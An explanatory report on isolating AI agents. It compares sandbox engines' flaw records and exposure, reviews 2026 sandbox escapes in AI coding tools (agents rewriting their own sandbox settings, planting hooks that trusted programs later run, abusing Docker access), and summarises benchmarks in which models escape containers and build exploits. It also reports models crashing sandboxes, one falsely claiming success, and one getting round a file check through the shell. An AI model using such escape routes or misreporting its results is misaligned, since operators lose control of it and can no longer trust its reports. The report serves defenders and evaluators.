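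Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, twice as many flaws would mean twice as many attacks to defend against. Talos's figures suggest that attacks are growing more slowly than published flaws, which rose by 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%.

The 1.4% is also a poor guide to the risk from any one escape flaw, because it averages over every kind of software and depends on which targets criminals and spies found worth the effort. A flaw in a website plug-in won't help an agent escape from runc, but a runc flaw that no criminal has bothered with might.

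Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams prioritize patches by evidence of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how much its failure would harm the business, because severity scores alone are not enough. By these criteria, an operator who runs agents' code would put the sandbox engine and the host's kernel near the top of the list, since untrusted code interacts with them all day.

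## Which kinds of sandbox have held up best?

Userspace kernels and microVMs have better public security records than containers and full virtual machines, but those records are also shorter. The table covers the whole CVE history of four engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared. It leaves out libkrun, which has no CVEs but has had little scrutiny.

| Engine | Kind of sandbox | CVEs | Escapes or possible escapes |
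|---|---|---|---|
| runc | container | 16 | 13 |
| gVisor | userspace kernel | 7 | 1 |
| Firecracker | microVM | 5 | 3 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | 3 | 1 |

gVisor's one escape dates from 2018, when a gap in its system call filter let a sandboxed program rename files on the host. Its short list means more than Cloud Hypervisor's, because people have searched gVisor harder. Google fuzzes it continuously and publishes the results, and researchers at Zhejiang University and the company Ant Group built a fuzzer specifically for it. On the other hand, gVisor's CVEs tend to appear months after the fixes, so the list may not yet include the most recent flaws.

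### What each kind exposes and reveals

Besides the data analysis described earlier, Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a lighter task a hundred times in each product. The task did little more than print a line of text. They also checked whether a sandboxed program could reach 14 features that past attacks on kernels or containers had used, and tried 28 ways of learning about the host.

| Product | Kind of sandbox | Different host system calls, light task | Risky features within reach (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) |
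|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | microVM | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| E2B | microVM | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Microsandbox | microVM | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | userspace kernel | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| Daytona | container | 57 | 11 | 10 |

The microVMs' system call counts hardly depend on what the program does. With the heavier data analysis, E2B's count stayed at 13 and the counts for the other two rose by three each. The program makes its requests to the guest kernel, and the software outside makes much the same few calls to keep the virtual machine running.

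In a container, the program's requests go to the host's kernel, so Daytona's 57 calls are only the ones this task needed. Daytona applies no filter, so hostile code could try all of the more than 400 calls that the kernel offers. The filters in E2B and gVisor would still limit an attacker who took over the sandbox software, but Microsandbox has none. In Arrakis, 32 of the 33 threads (strands of work within a program) have a filter. Only the main thread lacks one, so checking that thread alone would have wrongly suggested that Arrakis had no filter.

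Ranking the sandboxes by the 14 risky features gives a different order. gVisor ranks best because it doesn't implement several of them. Arrakis ranks worst, although it made the fewest system calls, partly because its default settings let programs run more virtual machines inside the first. Without that option it would score 11, the same as Daytona and Microsandbox.

Sandboxes with equal scores can still carry different risks. Most of these features belong to a kernel. In a microVM that is usually the guest kernel, so a successful attack would still leave the program inside the virtual machine, whereas in Daytona it is the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also stress that a program may be able to reach a feature without being able to exploit it.

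Leaks are more closely tied to the kind of sandbox. Daytona revealed the host's processor model, total memory, kernel version and disk serial numbers, among other things. An attacker can use the kernel version to work out which published flaws may still be unpatched, and a program can use a serial number to recognise the same machine on a later visit. One of Daytona's ten leaks appeared in only some test runs, depending on which disks the host had attached.

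gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name stored in its firmware, which on a rented machine can identify the cloud provider. Arrakis revealed only the processor model, and an operator can change the setting responsible. The difference between gVisor's two leaks and Arrakis's one is therefore unimportant: gVisor's developers had left two files unfinished, and Arrakis had one permissive default. Most of Daytona's leaks come from sharing the host's kernel, so fixing individual files would not remove the cause.

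### Why a small surface can still contain many flaws

You can't tell how many mistakes a sandbox's code contains from the size of its attack surface alone. Suppose one sandbox exposes 50,000 lines with one exploitable flaw per 5,000 lines, and another exposes 200,000 lines with one per 50,000. The smaller surface has ten exploitable flaws and the larger has four.

Counting system calls is a rough measure even of size. On Linux, programs send requests to KVM mainly through one system call, ioctl, which can carry many different commands. It counts as one call, although it gives programs access to much of KVM, where developers fixed the 16-year-old flaw in June 2026.

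Testing gives some idea of how many easy mistakes remain. None of the three microVM engines has a continuous public fuzzing programme like gVisor's. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks only compile them without running them. Firecracker has a build option that makes it easier for outsiders to fuzz, but its public code includes no fuzzer. runc has two small fuzzing programs, which an outside service runs. Companies may do more testing in private, but operators cannot judge that work.

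### The microVM flaws of 2026

Firecracker had gone more than five years without a new published flaw that could allow an escape when two appeared in early 2026. One, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity, was a memory error in a simulated device. It let code in the virtual machine write to off-limits memory in the Firecracker process on the host. An attacker would still have had to get past other protections in that process to run code there. Firecracker's developers released a fix on 7 April.

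The other flaw, rated 6.0, was in Firecracker's jailer, which could follow a misleading link and overwrite a file on the host. This gives an attacker less power than running code would, though overwriting the right file can do serious damage. Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no one who had demonstrated a full host takeover through either flaw.

Cloud Hypervisor's first published escape-class flaw followed on 14 May. It was a use-after-free error in the simulated disk that affected the default configuration and was rated 8.9. The project warned in its notice that an attacker could turn the flaw into a full escape, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov label it "potential", their term for a flaw that gives an attacker a starting point when nobody has published a complete attack. An engineer at Meta wrote the fix after a report from a member of the security team of Qubes OS, an operating system that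 separates a user's tasks into virtual machines.

Three months earlier, Cloud Hypervisor had fixed a flaw in its disk image handling that could expose data from the host. The flaw's severity rating was 7.2 in GitHub's database but 9.1 in the official CVE record, because the ratings differed on whether an attacker needed local access. An operator who updates immediately only for flaws rated 9 or above would have done so here only if they relied on the CVE record.

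The cluster may reflect more searching rather than worse code. Anthropic's models found the Firecracker memory error, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest that Cloud Hypervisor may have entered a period of active disclosure. Even so, operators can no longer rely on nobody having published an escape from these engines. They also need to account for the two 2026 flaws in the host's kernel, at least one of which was exploitable on a service built on Firecracker.

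Full virtual machines, which the study did not test, have the same basic boundary with far more code around it. They simulate displays, sound cards and other devices that a script drawing a sales chart never uses. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded after a test with an OpenAI cybersecurity model that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough". The firm also noted that even running one with a display adds exploitable code. MicroVMs leave out such devices, but the remaining ones can still contain flaws, as happened with Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor.

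### Official advice and the appeal of containers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice describes levels of isolation, ranging from an agent running alongside other work with no separation to an agent running on dedicated hardware. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and data downloaded in advance, the most robust choice.

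*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that agents may find weaknesses in their own controls and escape. The agency therefore advises organisations to use several layers of isolation and to check their settings regularly.

Windows offers both ordinary containers and hypervisor-isolated containers, which each run in a small virtual machine. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022) quotes Microsoft's position that "only hypervisor-isolated containers provide a security boundary". By this standard, an operator needs at least a hypervisor to contain untrusted code.

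Recent kernel flaws support that position for Linux too. *The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (Wiederhake, 2026) lists three from 2026, two of them with confirmed container escapes. One of those two was a use-after-free error that had been in the kernel since 2011. The other was a memory error in the handling of fragmented network traffic, which CISA has added to its list of exploited flaws.

Developers still choose containers, mostly for practical reasons. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Buffer Zone*, containers start faster than virtual machines and use a computer's resources more efficiently. Programs run almost as fast inside a container as outside one. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or userspace kernels, while much open-source agent software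 relies on Docker for performance and compatibility.

Stronger sandboxes differ in how much overhead they add. Agache and colleagues measured about 3 megabytes of memory overhead for each Firecracker microVM, compared with about 131 for a virtual machine using QEMU. Firecracker also starts quickly, so it largely avoids the slowness and waste that people have long complained about in virtual machines. But it needs hardware support for virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines do not offer.

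gVisor can do without that support but slows down programs that make many system calls. In 2019, Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. Opening and closing files could take far longer still. gVisor's developers have since rewritten much of the code involved, so the figures are out of date, but every request still needs extra work. An agent that mostly does arithmetic will barely notice, whereas one that installs packages and compiles large programs might.

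The need for compatibility also weakens containers. Docker's default filter blocks only 44 of more than 300 system calls so that almost any program will run. Wan, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Practical and effective sandboxing for Linux containers*, found that popular containers used less than 34% of the calls the filter allowed. They ran tests on eight containers, recorded the calls each one made, and blocked the rest. The resulting filters allowed 66 to 105 calls.

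A filter of this kind can block harmless behaviour that the tests missed. The automatic tests for the web server Nginx ran only 13.7% of its code, and Wan and colleagues warn of false alarms in practice. The problem is worse for an agent because, while Nginx does roughly the same job every day, an agent may write a new kind of program tomorrow, and nobody can record in advance which calls that program will need.

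### When the product matters more than the engine

The makers of a sandbox product may waste the strengths of the engine inside it or make up for some of the engine's weaknesses. Of the seven standard Linux protections that Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for, gVisor applied four by default, E2B two, Arrakis and Daytona one each, and Microsandbox none. Microsandbox's virtual machine leaked nothing about the host, but none of these protections would limit an attacker who broke out of it into the libkrun process.

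The counts do not rank the products, because the protections are part of the main barrier in gVisor but a backup behind the hypervisor in a microVM. The products are easier to compare by what operators can change. Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred from the products' code that operators can add all the missing protections that apply to the three microVM products without editing the source code, but did not test whether everything would still run. Daytona's permanent privileged mode rules out most of the protections, even though runc supports all seven.

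An outdated microVM can be less secure than an up-to-date container. One microVM product's default engine was old enough to lack the fix for a published possible escape, while Daytona, which uses containers, had a current version of runc. Daytona was therefore better patched against attackers who relied on published engine flaws. Its containers still exposed the host's whole kernel, though, so an operator who chose it for its newer engine would have had to keep the kernel just as current.

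The choice of engine limits how much separation an operator can get, and the actual amount depends on settings and updates. A careful operator can fix a bad default in an hour. Moving from containers to virtual machines takes more work, but it provides a separate kernel, which no container setting can do.

### Assuming the inner layer will fail

Browser makers have faced hostile code for longer than the makers of agent sandboxes have, and they no longer expect any single barrier to hold. Chrome's developers design each layer assuming that an attacker already controls the one inside it.

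The innermost barrier surrounds the engine that runs JavaScript. Its designers assume that an attacker can already change data in the engine's own region of memory, and try to keep those changes from affecting the rest of the process. Inside the region, the engine mostly refers to outside objects by their positions in a protected table rather than by their direct addresses, so a corrupted value can select only something the table already lists. Google said the barrier slows typical tasks by about 1%.

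If that barrier fails, the attacker controls the page-handling process, which has almost no rights of its own. On Linux, Chrome uses one mechanism to remove this process's access to files and the network, and another to filter its system calls to protect the kernel. The attacker can still send requests to the privileged broker, so the broker has to treat every request as hostile.

Chrome runs each website in a separate process, which limits what an attacker can gain without escaping the sandbox. This protection was first aimed at Spectre, and in 2019 Google extended it to cover cases where an attacker has completely taken over a page-handling process. The broker tracks which site each process belongs to and blocks its access to other sites' cookies and saved passwords. The change increased Chrome's memory use by around 10%, which Google accepted. Mozilla applied similar thinking to smaller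 pieces of code. Since 2021, Firefox has confined several outside libraries, including its spelling checker, so that a memory error in one should not compromise the process around it.

Some agent sandboxes have the same structure. In Firecracker, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to compromise the Firecracker process, and then get past a system call filter and the jailer. gVisor puts a filter around the Sentry for the same reason. But each extra layer adds code that can have its own flaws, as the jailer did. Layers also help less when one flaw gets an attacker past several at once, as the kernel flaw in Vercel's service did.

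An operator could also follow the browser approach by separating an agent's tasks. If the office manager's agent handles sales figures in one sandbox and contracts in another, a script that takes over the first finds no contracts there. The operator has to keep the passwords separate too, because a shared password would let the script fetch the contracts without escaping its sandbox.

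## What has gone wrong in the sandboxes of AI coding tools?

In 2026, researchers got past the sandboxes of five widely used AI coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In some cases, the agent could change the rules meant to confine it. In others, it obeyed the rules, but a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran something the agent had written. The researchers rarely had to attack a kernel or a hypervisor. Vendors fixed many of these problems, but they disagreed with the researchers and with one another about which ones counted as flaws.

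### A sandbox on the developer's own machine

A cloud service can run an agent's code on a machine that holds nothing else of value, then delete the sandbox. A coding assistant usually works on the developer's own computer, alongside other projects, saved passwords and keys to company servers. Anthropic uses both arrangements. Willison (2026) notes that the company's web product, Claude.ai, uses gVisor, while Claude Code relies on the operating system's sandboxing when it runs locally.

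Server sandboxes for AI-written code still fail in the same ways as older sandboxes. Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere, ran Python code from users or language models inside a Docker container. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes a mistake much like vm2's, in which untrusted code could reach an object that led back to the process confining it. An attacker could take full control inside the container, but not automatically of the host machine. The Hacker News (2026) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

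CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, notified Cohere on 19 February and published its notice on 21 April without a statement from the company. Cohere released version 1.0.1 as the fix and then retired the project, so users will get no further patches. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* lists version 1.0.1 as affected, which contradicts CERT/CC and could lead users to think the fix failed.

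Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands on a Mac can read most of the disk, but they can write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and they cannot use the network. The kernel enforces these limits through Seatbelt, a macOS feature that Chrome also uses.

Much of a sandbox's appeal is convenience. Without one, a cautious tool has to ask before each command, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's requests. People who approve nearly everything are probably not reading closely. A sandbox lets the tool run most commands without asking, but some need more access than the sandbox allows. In one of Cursor's modes, these go to a classifier, which can allow the command, ask the agent to try something else or ask the user, according to a copy of Cursor's documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes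 (2026).

The coding assistant also has to return its work to the developer. Other programs only display the picture of a chart that the office manager's agent returns, but a software project includes settings that specify commands for other programs to run. The editor and the developer's other tools read these settings outside the sandbox, often automatically.

### When the agent can change the rules

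*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that the security firm Cato found in Cursor, each with a severity of 9.8. In the first, Cursor decided which folders a command could write to based partly on a value that the agent supplied, so the agent could extend its own permissions. In the second, Cursor checked where links in file paths led, but treated a link as safe if the check failed. Either flaw let the agent overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, after which the agent's commands ran with all the developer's permissions. To exploit either flaw, an attacker only had to plant instructions in text that the agent would read.

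OpenAI had already made the first of these mistakes. Vulners' *CVE-2025-59532 Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* records that Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a folder chosen by the model as the sandbox's writable area.

Ravia points out that a remote attacker normally cannot choose a program's working folder or create links on someone else's computer. Programmers therefore had little reason to treat those operations as dangerous. An agent performs them routinely, and may do so because of instructions in a web page, so old, trusted code becomes part of the attack surface.

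Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected them four days later, saying its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to withstand, did not cover misuse of MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to other services. Cato's example was an ordinary project-tracking service, where an attacker would only need to get some text into the records. The rejection would make sense if the service itself were malicious and the user had chosen to install it.

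Cato appealed to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened the reports. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, though Cursor did not confirm the second fix until 1 June. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the official record of the link flaw, appeared on 25 June.

Claude Code had a related flaw on Linux, with a severity of 7.7. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of the security firm Cymulate explain in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* that its sandbox protected existing project settings but did not stop the agent from creating new ones. The new settings could include commands that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox the next time it started. The researchers reported the flaw on 5 January. Anthropic began handling the report the next day and deployed a fix on 21 January.

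Protection can also depend on which of its tools an agent uses. *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026) found in tests that Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompts blocked writes outside the project in their default modes. When the usual protections were bypassed, only Gemini CLI's file tool still checked the location. Gemini's model got around this check in all five runs by using the command line to reach the same location.

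### When a trusted program runs the agent's work

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor. In four of them, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and software outside the sandbox later ran it. The researchers, from the firm Pillar Security, argue that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts.

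Three of those four were in Cursor. One involved hooks, commands that a project can configure the editor to run at certain moments. According to NVD, Cursor could run hooks without separate approval, even if the agent had created them. The flaw had a severity of 8.5, and version 3.0 fixed it.

Another involved Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. CVELogic's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that let an agent alter Git's settings so that Git would later run the agent's commands. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5, and the flaw became public on 13 February. Cohen and colleagues then found that the repair, like runc's, was too narrow and had left a similar path open, because Cursor's rules still did not recognise all the places where Git keeps settings. Cursor corrected this in version 3.0.

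The other three findings had different causes. Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything that its developers had not forbidden, and they had missed some dangerous features of macOS. Codex had a list of safe commands that needed no approval, but it checked only a command's name, not the options that could make the command unsafe. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for it as a high-severity bug.

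The last finding affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Docker Desktop, which many developers keep running, starts containers with much broader access than a sandboxed agent has. An agent that could communicate with Docker Desktop could use it to do things the sandbox prohibited.

More cases followed in the autumn. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. Malicious pages could exploit these flaws to steal passwords and get agents to turn off their own safeguards.

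A stronger sandbox would not necessarily help. If an agent worked in a microVM but shared the project folder with an editor on the host, the editor could still run what the agent left there. Some developers therefore restrict what the agent can write. NVIDIA advises blocking all changes to agents' configuration files. Zed, another code editor, does not even let its agent request permission to change Git's settings.

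### Does this count as an escape?

Vendors reached different decisions on similar reports. The table covers two problems, each of which researchers reported to three vendors, and shows the outcomes at the time of publication in April and July 2026.

| What the agent could do | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tool's own settings | Claude Code | Fixed in 16 days |
| Change the tool's own settings | Codex | Closed as "informational" after eight days |
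| Change the tool's own settings | Gemini CLI | Acknowledged, with no decision after 90 days |
| Use Docker Desktop's wider access | Cursor | Fixed and rated high severity |
| Use Docker Desktop's wider access | Codex | Paid for, but classed as "informational" |
| Use Docker Desktop's wider access | Gemini CLI | Described as a documented risk |

OpenAI closed the report about Codex's settings, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the settings required the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that injection was only the means of delivery, and that the flaw was that a sandboxed tool could write the sandbox's own settings, which they had demonstrated without any approval request appearing. They received no substantive answer.

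Their argument is persuasive, because a sandbox is meant to limit the damage after something has gone wrong with the agent. The organisers of Pwn2Own took a similar view, and Rashidi notes that entries in its coding-agent category could start from a hostile web page or code repository. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, although some had already been reported to the vendors.

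OpenAI has a better case on Docker. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, reports that the company agreed the behaviour was unintended but said that Codex's current permissions block such connections unless the user allows them. Docker warns that only trusted users should control its software. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), by the maintainer of another agent sandbox, calls this a classic problem in container security. The maintainer turned Docker access off by default and added a warning for anyone who enables it. Users who enable it have then at least made a choice, whereas a risk described only in the documentation may surprise those who never read it.

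Google downgraded both Antigravity findings, calling them difficult to exploit because the victim would have to fall for a trick or trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar replied that developers take that risk every day, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. However, CyberScoop reported in April that Google had patched an earlier Antigravity flaw that also depended on prompt injection.

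A coding tool may treat a project as trusted as soon as the user opens it. Cursor can ask users whether they trust a new project, but according to the June 2026 documentation saved by Tech Dev Notes, this feature is off by default and its restricted mode breaks the AI features. Cursor recommends using a basic text editor for untrusted code. Trust prompts can also fail to protect users. Rashidi confirmed two Claude Code flaws, since patched, that could run a project's code or leak the user's data before the user had agreed to trust the project.

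A sandbox designed to protect the host from an agent can't reasonably be expected to stop an attacker who is already on the host. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a way to gain full control inside the virtual machine of Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, and remove its network limits. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

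Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Pillar's researchers see the problem as one of trust, not a classic sandbox escape. But the code that the agent wrote still ends up with access that the sandbox was supposed to deny, which is what matters to the developer. Cursor's own advisories also use the word "escape".

A sandbox still blocks many direct attacks by an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems, so Cohen and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that such an agent "was never sandboxed in the first place". A coding agent also has to write code that someone will eventually run. If a developer runs a program in which the agent has put something malicious, the agent has misused access that it needed for the job. But if the editor runs a hidden command on its own, the developer has no chance to refuse. Vendors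 can prevent this second case without making the agent useless, for example by requiring approval before anything the agent wrote can run automatically.

### What the research covers

Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's July 2026 survey, five propose ways to isolate agents and six propose finer control over permissions, but none of them compares the two approaches on a shared test. A company therefore can't tell from these papers whether a stronger sandbox or stricter permissions would help it more.

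One study in the survey collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and used a language model to look for ways around them. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. None of the papers proposing isolation or permission systems tested its own defence against those bypasses.

Every enforcement system in the survey also depends on its rules being correct, and the developers of Cursor and Claude Code had made mistakes in theirs. Another common weakness Rashidi identifies is that systems check a permission or a file once and then keep trusting it after it has changed.

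None of the 17 categories is devoted to ordinary programs that act on an agent's files outside the sandbox, even though vendors were fixing such flaws by February. The survey may have missed relevant work because its search was not exhaustive and eight categories contain only one paper each. Rashidi did not repeat the experiments.

A newer design, *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), assumes that an attacker already controls the coding agent. The agent can reach its project folder only through a separate program, which checks and records every read and write. This is slower than direct access, but the record could help the developer's other tools distinguish the agent's files from the developer's own. Cohen and colleagues consider that distinction necessary before those tools run anything.

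## How well can AI models escape sandboxes in tests?

The strongest AI models can usually escape a container that has a known weakness. In a public test in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of 90 runs and solved every task at least once. Models do less well against real software that nobody has weakened on purpose, but those scores are rising too.

### A container with a planted weakness

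Researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built the SandboxEscapeBench test. Each of its 18 tasks puts a model in a container with one deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes reaches the virtual machine rather than the researchers' own computers. A file in the virtual machine holds a short secret text called a flag. To succeed, the model has to submit the exact text, which it should be able to read only by leaving the container.

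Eight of the 18 tasks rely on insecure settings. The other ten rely on software flaws with CVE numbers, including Dirty COW and the runc flaws from 2019 and 2024. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based largely on how long an experienced professional would need. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of a task differed by more than two points.

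Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on each task. They told the model in the prompt that it was in a container and had to get out, but not what the weakness was. The model had a command line, an internet connection and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. It had no search tool. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

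### Half of the runs, and none of the hardest tasks

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the first round, each succeeding in about half of its runs. Both succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3 and failed every run at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models succeeded much less often, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18% of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

The published percentages for Opus 4.5 correspond to these numbers of runs:

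| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | Successful runs by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | up to 30 minutes | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0 of 25 |

That makes 44 of 90 runs, or 49%. Marchand and colleagues also give 56% for the same model, without explaining the difference. The 56% is most likely the share of tasks the model solved at least once, since 10 of 18 is 56% and they use that measure for Mythos Preview in the same passage.

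If so, Opus 4.5 solved four of the seven level 3 tasks, succeeding in 14 of 20 runs on those four, and never solved the other three. Repeated attempts would then help less than one would expect from its 40% average success rate. Five independent tries with a 40% chance each would produce at least one success 92% of the time, but Opus 4.5 solved only 57% of these tasks with five tries at each.

Scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but succeeded in only 27% of runs. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. It also gave up early in 92% of the failures they examined, and about 46% of its runs contained language that resembled a refusal. Its score may understate what it could do if it persisted. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, falsely claimed success in 87% of its failures and submitted an average of 21 wrong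 flags per run, so an agent's own report of an escape is poor evidence that one happened.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models a lot, which suggests that trouble finding the weakness held them back early on. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

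During development, the models found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended. Two relied on default login credentials left on the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the one under test. The researchers closed all four. In its own summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI points out how easily such gaps appear even when a security-conscious team designs the set-up.

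### What more effort buys

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model used, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds in 20% of runs with 10,000 tokens and 30% with 100,000 would succeed in about 40% with a million. The starting success rate and the size of the gain depend on the model and the tasks.

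Many of the early runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker or a misbehaving agent could afford many attempts. For a given budget, the choice between one long attempt and several short ones depends on the weakness. On some tasks, nearly all successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that a shorter attempt would have failed. On others, the successful runs varied widely in length, so several short attempts might work better.

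The logarithmic pattern is an average over many weaknesses, and individual weaknesses may not follow it. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against assuming a weakness is safe because models failed to exploit it with a small budget.

### Mythos Preview solves every task

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In those four and a half months, the share of tasks that the best Claude model solved at least once rose from 56% to 100%, and the share of successful runs rose from 49% to 84%.

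Some of the gain may have come from a larger token budget. The researchers gave the newer models 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as before. In the invented example, a 40-fold increase would add 16 percentage points. But the budget alone does not explain Mythos Preview's result, because Claude Opus 4.6 had the same budget and failed 31 of its 90 runs, while Mythos Preview failed 14.

The public tasks can no longer show whether a later model is better than Mythos Preview at solving them. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

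### Failed attempts that crash the sandbox

In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview tried an attack that crashed the container or virtual machine, which left it unable to run commands. The other new models also crashed their sandboxes, though less consistently.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
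| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Marchand and colleagues found the crashes with an automated search of the failed runs. Across all the long runs, 18 of 75 crashes took down the entire virtual machine, typically after an attack on the kernel. The other 57 affected only the container or the software that managed it. Most crashes came early, and a model can't make use of its remaining tokens in a broken sandbox, so the crashes may also explain why success on the harder tasks stopped rising with more tokens.

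The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. An operator can treat an unexplained crash as a possible escape attempt, and crash-monitoring software is simple to run. But it would miss an agent that escapes without causing a crash, and Mythos Preview reached the flag in 76 runs. Some systems also restart a crashed container automatically, which could give the agent another try before anyone investigates the first.

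### Turning known flaws into attacks

SandboxEscapeBench uses a few well-known weaknesses. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 flaws that had affected real software. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The model then had two hours to develop an attack that ran code with unauthorized access. A second AI model checked that the attack used the intended flaw.

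Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model tested succeeded on more than 15. For these runs, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses. They then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
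|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The kernel results are the most relevant to containers because the model had to break out of a restricted environment that shared the kernel it was attacking. GPT-5.5 escaped using 11% of the kernel flaws without the extra defences and 4% with them. The defences stopped most attacks in every category, but they would not reliably protect an operator with an unpatched kernel.

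These totals leave out attacks that exploited a different flaw from the intended one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with those attacks included, Mythos Preview obtained 226 flags, GPT-5.5 obtained 210 and Opus 4.6 obtained 36. The stricter count is better for comparing models, but an operator would suffer the same damage whichever flaw the agent used.

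With six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes, while the stronger Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. These attacks cost more than the early container escapes. GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per flaw, or about $260 per success, counting failures. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way.

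For these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic switched off the filters that normally block such requests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack, and the filters usually stopped it before it ran any commands.

Newer models score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists these results:

| Model | ExploitGym success rate |
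|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

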